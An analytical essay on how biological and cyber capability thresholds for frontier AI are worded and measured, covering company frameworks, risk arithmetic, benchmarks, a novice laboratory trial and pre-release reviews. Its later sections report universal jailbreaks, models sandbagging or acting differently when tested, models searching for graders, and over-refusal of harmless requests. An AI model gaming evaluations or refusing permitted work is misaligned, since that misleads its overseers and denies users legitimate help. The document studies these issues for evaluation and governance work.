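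A fixed baseline date prevents models from gradually escaping the threshold. Suppose each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 10% relative to the model before it. Each increase is small, but with the tenth model the chance is about 2.6 times what it was before the first. The drawback of a fixed date is that the comparison becomes more hypothetical every year. Holding back one model also prevents little harm if people can download an equally capable one for free.

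Google considers other companies' public models at a later stage, when it decides whether the risk of a release is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Koessler and colleagues worry about a more extreme form of this argument, in which a company also counts the systems it expects from competitors. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. Google counts only models that are already public, but the least careful developer could still loosen the standard for everyone else.

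None of the companies puts a number on the uplift. Anthropic writes "significantly" for CB-1 and OpenAI writes "meaningful" for High, which is little better than the word in the Seoul statement. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is more specific. The model must be able to stand in for one of a small group of world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests hundreds) whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, so testers can at least compare its work with a specialist's. This wording dates from May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which could also describe what a search engine does.

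OpenAI adds that the help must be enough to "enable" novices to create the threat. This is a stricter test than helping them, but it is unclear how reliably they would have to succeed. For example, a model might raise a novice's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and it is unclear whether that would count as enabling them. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticizes the High wording for leaving it unclear what the capability is about.

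OpenAI and Anthropic define severity very differently. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's CB-2 refers to events comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions, or worse. Its CB-1 refers to "catastrophic damages" without giving a figure. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples of catastrophic risk. Read literally, these definitions would make an attack that killed 5,000 people severe for OpenAI but possibly not catastrophic for Anthropic.

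Companies can also work with several definitions at once. Anthropic addresses statutory definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers biological risks to meet specific regulatory obligations. A threshold agreed between governments might therefore exist alongside the companies' own for years.

There is near agreement that the threshold should describe the model without its safeguards. The Seoul ministers wrote of risks "absent appropriate mitigations", and Google uses almost the same words. This is sensible because someone who steals the model can remove its filters. If the threshold counted safeguards, a developer could also keep a dangerous model below it by adding a filter that nobody outside the company has tried to break.

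Safeguards are considered afterwards, when someone decides whether a model that has crossed the threshold can be released. Helen King of Google DeepMind said the company would not launch a model at the critical level without appropriate mitigations, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the model would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. A government could likewise base its review trigger on the model without safeguards and its red line on the model with them.

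It would also have to say what counts as a release. Google may skip its full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers.

### The American definition of 2023

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 put a biological threshold into an official US government definition. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. One example of such a task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Adding safeguards did not take a model outside the definition.

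"Substantially" is as vague as "meaningfully", but developers didn't have to interpret it to know whether they had to report. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Specialised biology models are usually much smaller than general-purpose ones, so a single threshold high enough to exempt ordinary chatbots would have exempted them too.

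Developers above the general figure had to notify the government before development, report who possessed the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) and how they were secured, and share red-teaming results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the definition is now only a precedent. It is useful because officials described the danger broadly and used a crude number to decide which developers had to report.

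### The wordings side by side

In the table, "open" means that the wording leaves the point for whoever applies it to decide. The Google row is based on the commentary's description of Google's biological level and the general definition in Google's framework.

| Wording | Actor | Task | Baseline | Size of uplift | Severity | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul statement, 2024** | Any non-state actor | Developing, producing, acquiring or using a chemical or biological weapon, or its means of delivery | Open | Open: "meaningfully" | Open: "severe" | Left out |
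| **US order, 2023 (revoked)** | Non-experts | Designing, making, acquiring or using a weapon | Open | Open: "substantially" | Open: "serious risk" | Left out |
| **Anthropic, CB-1** | People with a basic technical background | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Open | Open: "significantly" | Open: "catastrophic damages" | Left out |
| **Anthropic, CB-2** | Well-resourced team | Whole route to a novel weapon | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | COVID-19 or worse | Left out |
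| **OpenAI, High** | People with a basic relevant background | Creating a known threat | Tools of 2021 | Partly open: "meaningful", and enough to "enable" | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Left out |
| **OpenAI, Critical** | An expert, or nobody | Developing a novel threat, or completing the full cycle unaided | Open | Partly open: "enable"; the second branch needs full automation | For novel threats, comparable to the most dangerous US category of agents | Left out |
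| **Google, critical level** | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Other public models, considered only at the release decision | Open: "material risk" | "Severe", above "significant" | Left out |

CB-2 is the most complete of these, but the non-state actors who worried the Seoul ministers include people with far less training, and the thresholds for those people are worded more loosely. CB-1 and OpenAI's High level both concern people with modest training and known weapons, yet they differ on the relevant background, the task, the baseline and the severity. If one company says its model has crossed its threshold and the other says its model has not, the public cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

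The thresholds also trigger different responses. At both of its thresholds, Anthropic commits to at least its existing "ASL-3" protections, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists as classifier guards (filters that detect dangerous requests), access controls and security controls. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If both companies found that their models help experts to design novel weapons, only OpenAI's own rules would require it to stop development.

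### Deriving the threshold from a limit on risk

None of these wordings defines well how much uplift is too much. Koessler and colleagues would set that amount by working back from a limit on risk, as the first section explained. They accept that developers may have to start with a few key scenarios, because fully modelling every route to harm is extremely difficult.

The risk limit needs to be drafted as carefully as a capability threshold. Drafters have to choose how many scenarios it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers during a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which barely changed the total. But a government that set a separate limit for every biological scenario, all at the same level, would tolerate more risk each time an official thought of a new one.

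The period a limit covers also matters, because developing a biological weapon may take several years. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's business cycle, but much of the harm from a release could come later. The limit should also be stated as an absolute increase in harm, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Somebody then has to choose the number. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, but those limits differ. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

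An invented example shows what happens once a government has chosen. Suppose people make 20 attempts at a biological attack each year, 0.05% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

20 × 0.0005 × 10,000 = 100 a year.

The government decides that a new model may add at most 50 expected deaths, raising the total from 100 to 150. If the number of attempts and the deaths per success stay the same, the success rate may rise from 0.05% to 0.075%. The capability threshold would therefore be the ability to make attackers 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

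Now suppose the true success rate without the model is 0.5%. Expected deaths are already 1,000 a year, and the same limit allows 1,050, so the success rate may rise only to 0.525%, or 1.05 times its old value. If the government had written 1.5 into its threshold, it would have permitted 500 extra deaths a year, ten times its own limit.

History is little help in choosing between the two rates, because a decade without a success would only weakly favour the lower one. With 20 attempts a year, the probability of no successes in ten years is about 90% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher one.

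The success rate may rise by 0.025 percentage points in both versions, but writing that figure into the threshold would not remove the need to know the original rate. No tester can observe the success rate of real attacks. A trial can show that novices with the model completed, say, 1.5 times as many practice tasks, but converting that ratio into percentage points requires the original rate, which nobody knows.

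The absolute figure also depends on how many people try, which the model itself could change. In the first section's example, if the model encouraged more people and attempts rose from 20 to 30, expected deaths would reach 150 even if no one's chance of success improved. A threshold based only on uplift would not account for this increase.

The calculation can show which guess matters most and whether a proposed threshold is far out of line with the harm that ministers say they will accept, but governments shouldn't treat the multiplier it produces as precise. Google DeepMind makes similarly limited use of estimates in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. It looks for scenarios in which the model could lead to additional expected harm at a severe scale, calls the estimates "highly uncertain", and uses them to decide which scenarios to prioritize.

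There are still good reasons to set a risk limit. A regulator that sets one doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, so companies can look for cheaper or better ones. And a company that releases a model has accepted some added risk even if nobody wrote it down, so refusing to choose a limit doesn't avoid the moral question.

The most practical objection is that no single organisation has all the information needed to fill in the formula. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on how many people might attempt an attack and how capable those people are. Government institutes that test models are well placed to combine the two, though less so if intelligence agencies won't share what they know with foreign partners.

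To discourage artificially low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one person controls the total. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lenient, if the benefits are large or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. That is reasonable when the estimates are this unreliable, but it gives the company back much of the discretion that a limit set in advance was supposed to remove, so the approach is safer when a regulator applies it.

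### Broad wording and narrow wording

Broad wording is politically useful because governments will sign it. Twenty-seven accepted "meaningfully assist" because each could keep its own interpretation of the phrase. Broad wording also lasts longer, since it doesn't mention any test that will be obsolete in a year, and it doesn't reveal to attackers what testers look for.

The drawback appears when the signatories apply the threshold to a real model and disagree. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in its own policy. It says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. To address this, Anthropic would prefer third parties to judge developers' arguments and countries that regulate to harmonise their standards of evidence.

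Under a narrow wording for the same danger, a model might cross the threshold if, with its safeguards off, science graduates using it complete at least twice as many of 40 set tasks as graduates using only the tools of 2023 (the figures are invented). Testers in London, Washington and Tokyo could all apply that. But developers could train a model to do badly on tasks like the 40, and a model that helps in some unforeseen way would not cross the threshold. This wording also shares a problem with the previous example, because nobody knows how many deaths "twice" corresponds to.

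A more basic problem is that a precise number can mean different things in different laboratories. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on AI capabilities, based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity might help as a general filter, as compute does, but it doesn't measure how much a model helps with biological weapons.

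A better compromise would follow the 2023 order, which pairs broad words in the main text with a measurable test that officials can replace. The main text of the Manchester Compact could still be much more definite than the Seoul phrase. It might cover a model that, without its safeguards, enables people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known biological weapon capable of killing thousands, when they could not have done so with the tools of 2023. Each part of that definition has a close parallel in a document that a government or large developer has already published.

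The word "enables" would still be open to dispute, so the institutes could define it in an annex with a trial design, a score and a date for revising both. They could choose the trial design themselves, but ministers should have to approve the score, because it determines how much extra danger the public has to accept.

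## How to measure whether a model has crossed the threshold

To write such an annex, the institutes would have to choose among tests that take from a few hours of computing to months in a laboratory. The quick tests examine only the model. Uplift concerns what a person can do with the model, and only the longer tests measure that directly, so most judgments about biological thresholds are inferred from the quick ones.

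### Question sets and troubleshooting tests

The easiest evidence to gather comes from a fixed list of questions with agreed answers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions about experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. Models first beat them in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model's score was up to 60% higher than theirs in relative terms, or about 61% on the test. UK AISI planned regular editions, but no second one seems to have appeared.

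A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that a novice would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or be able to follow a correct one. A low score is more informative, because a model that lacks the knowledge can hardly pass it on.

Troubleshooting questions, which are about why an experiment went wrong, come closer to what a novice needs. The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the nonprofit SecureBio. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts answered portions of the test's 322 questions and averaged 22%, while the newest models scored between 55% and 61%. METR (2026), in a post by one of the researchers on the laboratory trial described below, reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

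The strict marking helps explain why experts average only 22%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives the results of 13 open models, explains that each question lists four to ten statements and that a model gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If errors are independent, someone who judges each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get all five right only 24% of the time, and someone who is right 90% of the time would do so 59% of the time. The models do outscore the experts, but their lead in accuracy on individual statements may be much smaller than the scores suggest.

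A threshold that cites this test would also have to name the version. Reflection AI used the July 2026 release, which has 279 questions, and ran only the 107 that don't need images. In the table, "below" means the human average or median was lower than the figure given.

| Test | Reported by | Human experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | UK AISI | 38% | About 61% (best) |
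| Biology troubleshooting | UK AISI | 44% | Just over 80% (best) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions | Hindustan Times | 22% | 55–61% (newest) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 107 text-only questions | Reflection AI | 21.1% | 56.4% (best open model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Reflection AI | Below 31% | 48.3–61% (all 13 models) |
| World-Class Biology, free-form research questions | Reflection AI | Below 14% | 47.9% (best open model) |

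Every one of these open models would cross a threshold that required only beating experts on such questions. But biology novices who took the Virology Capabilities Test with the help of language models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, which is better than the experts but only about half of what the newest models score alone. The novices may have used older models, so the comparison is rough, but a good deal of a model's ability seems not to carry over to the person using it.

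Written questions are also tidier than laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because the charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out its ambiguity. A model may also have seen the answers in training. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an internal OpenAI test that avoids this problem by using 21 experimental results that seven academics have not yet made public. The test is small, as tests built from unpublished work probably have to be.

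### Written plans, agent tasks and red-teaming

In a harder test, UK AISI has models write a full set of instructions for a laboratory procedure and scores each plan from 1 to 10, where a plan scoring below 5 lacks an essential component. It then had some of the plans tried in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid. In a related study, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as a group with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

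Odds are easy to misread. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the other group had, which is 2.7 times as many people. That is still a large effect, and the study measured people's performance rather than a model's. But it shows only that novices can get a workable plan from a model, and nobody had to carry one out.

Agent tasks give the model tools and let it work through several steps by itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026) combines biology with software, and leading models match or exceed experts on it. In one laboratory check, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a robot. Agent tasks are most relevant to a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level, which covers a model that can work without human intervention. According to Turner, OpenAI's November 2026 system card includes a simulated laboratory workflow for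 the model to run alone.

Reflection AI ran two DNA-design tasks from the benchmark and acknowledged their limits. Each had only ten target sequences, and nobody ordered or assembled any DNA. Its own model, Beam, averaged 27.9% on one task, or 51.6% if only the best of three attempts counted. The higher figure applies to a user who can tell a good attempt from a bad one, which a novice may not be able to do. Three other models marked that task against a rubric and gave little credit for approaches it did not cover, so an unforeseen method that worked could have counted as a failure.

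Expert red-teaming is better at finding unforeseen risks. Specialists question the model over hours or days, follow up on surprising answers, and may find a route to harm that nobody wrote a test for. But the result depends on the experts. Another team might not reproduce it, and a specialist may fill gaps in the model's advice without noticing that a novice could not.

UK AISI's published red-teaming results mostly concern safeguards. In every system it tested, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method of attack that works for many kinds of harmful request. Finding one took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. These times help in judging whether a model above the threshold is safe to release, but are of little use in judging whether a model is above it. UK AISI warns that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that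 the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

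The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included irrelevant materials, but no instructions beyond safety training. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models beforehand. Those judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

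Hong and colleagues preregistered their main outcome as completing a core sequence of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results favored the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, all except the final step in molecular cloning.

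Because so few people finished the sequence, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered analysis. It still gives the best single estimate from the trial because it uses much more of the data.

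Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Some participants also got little out of the models. Two in five never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. By contrast, UK AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It has not published enough detail to explain why its results differ.

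The participants fit the companies' thresholds fairly well. Most were undergraduates, half of all participants came from biological fields, and few had much experience, so they resemble the people in Anthropic's CB-1. The internet group had no AI, which is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline. The tasks fit less well because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which an attacker would have to do. On the other hand, an attacker might have more than eight weeks.

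### Why the null result does not rule out uplift

Before the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that gap. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were far lower, and a trial is much less able to detect a difference between groups when successes are rare.

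Suppose AI had truly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 317.

That is roughly 320 per group, or more than four times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and would still need about 250. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

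A trial with 640 participants on the same timetable would take about 100,000 hours of their time. Easier tasks would require fewer participants. If 30% of the control group could finish, about 40 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling. But uplift on an easy task may be weak evidence of uplift on the hard steps that presumably hold attackers back. Counting intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues also did, is a reasonable compromise, although participants can complete more steps without making the final product.

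The trial's pooled estimate is hard to reconcile with a fivefold uplift on a typical task, at least for these models and users. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold result in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The trial is useful evidence that mid-2025 models were below a threshold set at fivefold uplift. It is almost no help with a threshold of 1.5, the figure in the earlier invented example, because 1.5 is well inside the trial's interval.

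No laboratory trial using 2026 models seems to have been published. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) instead re-examined the trial participants' conversations with the models. They found that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models advise more accurately. This weakens the most reassuring explanation of the trial's result, that novices failed because they lacked skills that no text can teach. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the same novices could get a different result with better models.

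Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills and that inexperience is therefore a weak defence. They may be right, but more accurate advice does not necessarily make novices more successful. Only another trial could show how much the improved advice helps them in the laboratory.

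Results from computer tasks give some reason to expect that part of it would. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses the laboratory trial alongside a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a trial that recruits only novices leaves out people whom the models would help more.

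Trials like this are rare because they are slow and difficult to run. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab, and much of its value lies in its lessons for designing such studies. Money may now be less of an obstacle in Britain. The country's new AI Biosecurity Lab, meant partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Repeating the trial with 320 people per group would be a good use of some of that money.

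### What ten attempts can show

In cybersecurity, testers can watch a model attempt an entire attack, because a simulated network harms nobody. UK AISI built a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, running from the first reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model became the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. A newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

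It is obvious whether an attempt at this simulation succeeded, which is never true of a written biology plan. But each version made only ten attempts. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65% for the older version, which succeeded 3 times, and from about 26% to 88% for the newer one, which succeeded 6 times. If both versions had a true success rate near 50%, a gap at least this large would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first simulation alone therefore does not establish that the newer version is better, though it probably is, since it also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

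If three governments agreed to review any model that completes the simulation at least half the time, they would review the second version but not the first, based on their scores, although both intervals include 50%. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would have four or fewer successes in ten attempts about 38% of the time, and so would not get a review it should have had. Even a model that fails all ten attempts could have a true success rate of up to 31%.

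Running about 100 attempts would reduce the margin of error to roughly ten percentage points either way, and in cybersecurity the extra attempts require only computing time. Alternatively, the rule could account for the uncertainty by requiring a review unless the whole interval lies below 50%. With ten attempts, two successes would then be enough to trigger a review, since the upper end of the interval is 56% for two successes and 45% for one. This rule would also help a developer who thinks its model has been flagged unfairly, because it could run another 90 attempts to narrow the interval.

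The number of attempts a pass mark allows, which divided London and Washington in an earlier example, matters here too. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and an attacker whose failures go unnoticed needs only one success. This simulation can't show whether failures would go unnoticed, because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access to them, but it can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

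### When scores understate or overstate the model

Any of these scores may be too low because testers did not draw out the model's full ability. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its tools and instructions, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. In the 32-step simulation, Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes.

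For its trend estimates, UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that results are comparable over time, and it accepts that this understates what models can do. That is sensible for measuring trends, but to test whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers need to try as hard as a well-funded attacker would. UK AISI can't always do this because it often lacks the access needed to train a model further, which someone who had stolen or downloaded the model could do freely.

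Test results also depend on which version of the model is tested. Epoch AI points out that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results from an early version, while the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Trivial errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. In Reflection AI's biology tests, some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the software would have treated clear answers as missing if nobody had noticed.

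A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs that models were doing it unprompted. It found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, although in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently. UK AISI could only find what models had written down, and the search covered models up to 2025. It has also tried detectors that use a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models but less well on a larger one with a more complex task.

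Some newer models try to find out how they will be graded. In the DNA-design tasks of November 2026, Reflection AI found that Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, searched their test environments for graders, rubrics or instructions but found nothing that helped. GLM-5.2, which barely mentioned grading, did as well on the first task as the models that looked into it most, so the searching doesn't seem to have distorted the scores this time.

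A model's score will be too high if it finds the answer key and too low if it recognises the test and becomes cautious. Because the bias could go in either direction, testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin. They have to read the transcripts, which takes expert time that a quick test was supposed to save.

### Acting when crossing cannot be ruled out

Developers rarely have proof that a model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, because every recent model passes the cheap tests and a laboratory trial was too small to detect a doubling. Most have adopted a precautionary rule under which a company that can no longer show its model is below the threshold acts as if the model has crossed it.

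In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, a step it called precautionary. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could do so. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Google also increased its precautions that year, according to Hindustan Times.

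OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a cyber threshold in 2026. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*. The level partly concerns attacks on hardened targets without human help. Even a perfect score in a simulation without defenders could not have proved that Astra was capable of such attacks, so waiting for proof from this kind of test would have delayed the decision indefinitely.

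The case for the rule depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that adding safeguards to a harmless model wastes $100 million, and that leaving a dangerous one without them causes an expected $10 billion of harm. Adding the safeguards is then worthwhile if the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. If the response is instead to stop development, which wastes $5 billion if the model is harmless, the probability has to exceed about 33%. The same arithmetic supports setting a review trigger lower than a red line, as suggested in the first section.

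Besides costing money, false alarms deny help to people with harmless requests. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam complies with only 81.5% of harmless requests. During one stage of its safety training, the model got better at refusing harmful requests but worse at answering harmless ones. Many of the people whom strict biology filters turn away will be students and researchers, including some who work on vaccines.

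The laboratory trial partly tests the first of these decisions, because participants could use Claude Opus 4 without its classifiers, among other models. Anthropic's alarm looks false based on the main result, but the pooled estimate leaves open that AI may have given novices a modest advantage, and the trial could not rule out a 2.5-fold one. Anthropic also had to decide before the trial began. The decision was reasonable even if the model turns out to have been harmless, because unnecessary filters do less harm than a successful attack.

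Failing to detect that a model has crossed the threshold does the most harm when nobody can reverse the release. Reflection AI published Beam's weights, so anyone can download the model, and UK AISI found that people can cheaply remove the refusals trained into such models. Yet Reflection AI assessed Beam as having a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons, although it beat the expert benchmarks in virology and had the highest score of the 13 models on the pathogen test. The other 12 were also open, and if Reflection AI reasoned that people can already get the same help elsewhere, it chose a different baseline from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. But Anthropic and OpenAI responded to similar evidence with strict protections, even though they could still have added them later, while Reflection AI gave a reassuring rating to a model it can't take back.

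A government that adopts the precautionary rule would have to decide in advance what evidence is enough to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. For biology, it could require a trial whose interval lies entirely below a stated multiple, such as three. The 2025 trial's pooled estimate would have met that standard for that summer's models, but nobody has yet run a trial that could meet it for the models now on sale.

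## What happens in a pre-release review

No company is likely to hold back a finished model for the eight weeks such a trial takes, so pre-release reviews rely on quicker tests. Because most reviews so far have depended on voluntary agreements, the developer and the institute negotiate almost every step. The terms they agree on before testing starts, such as which version of the model the testers get and which safeguards are off, limit what the testers can find.

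### The first joint tests

In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. The British institute had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet earlier that year, according to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark cited in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

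Nothing in the institutes' accounts suggests that a threshold triggered either test. Both seem to have followed from standing agreements. AISI announced in April 2024 that Britain and the United States had agreed to test models together. In August the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST said the institute would work closely with the British to give both companies feedback on safety. Under such agreements, the institutes test a model even when nobody suspects a problem. But they had no threshold to compare the results with, and nobody had agreed what would happen if the results were bad.

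Each institute ran its own tests. Staff began with a set of practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They adjusted their prompts and software, ran the full set of tests, and reviewed the results. With o1, some faults remained after the full run, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again.

The Sonnet review covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 review covered the same areas except safeguards. In both, the institutes ran the same tests on models already on sale, including GPT-4o and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see whether the new model added anything. But because this baseline changes with every release, small improvements can add up to a large one that no single review shows.

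The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, except for o1's second figure on apprentice-level challenges, which is from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
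| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber challenges | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Several of these gaps are too small to mean much. On the 40 public challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14, a difference smaller than the standard error of about three challenges, or seven percentage points. The o1 model solved 18, including three in cryptography that no other model solved. Its two scores on the apprentice-level challenges can't both be right if they describe the same test. The discrepancy did little harm in 2024, but under a 40% threshold the two scores would have led to opposite decisions.

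The American institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about research tasks. Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of them, but it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when given bioinformatics software. The British institute withheld its biology findings for both models, so the public evidence on the most serious danger came mainly from the American multiple-choice test.

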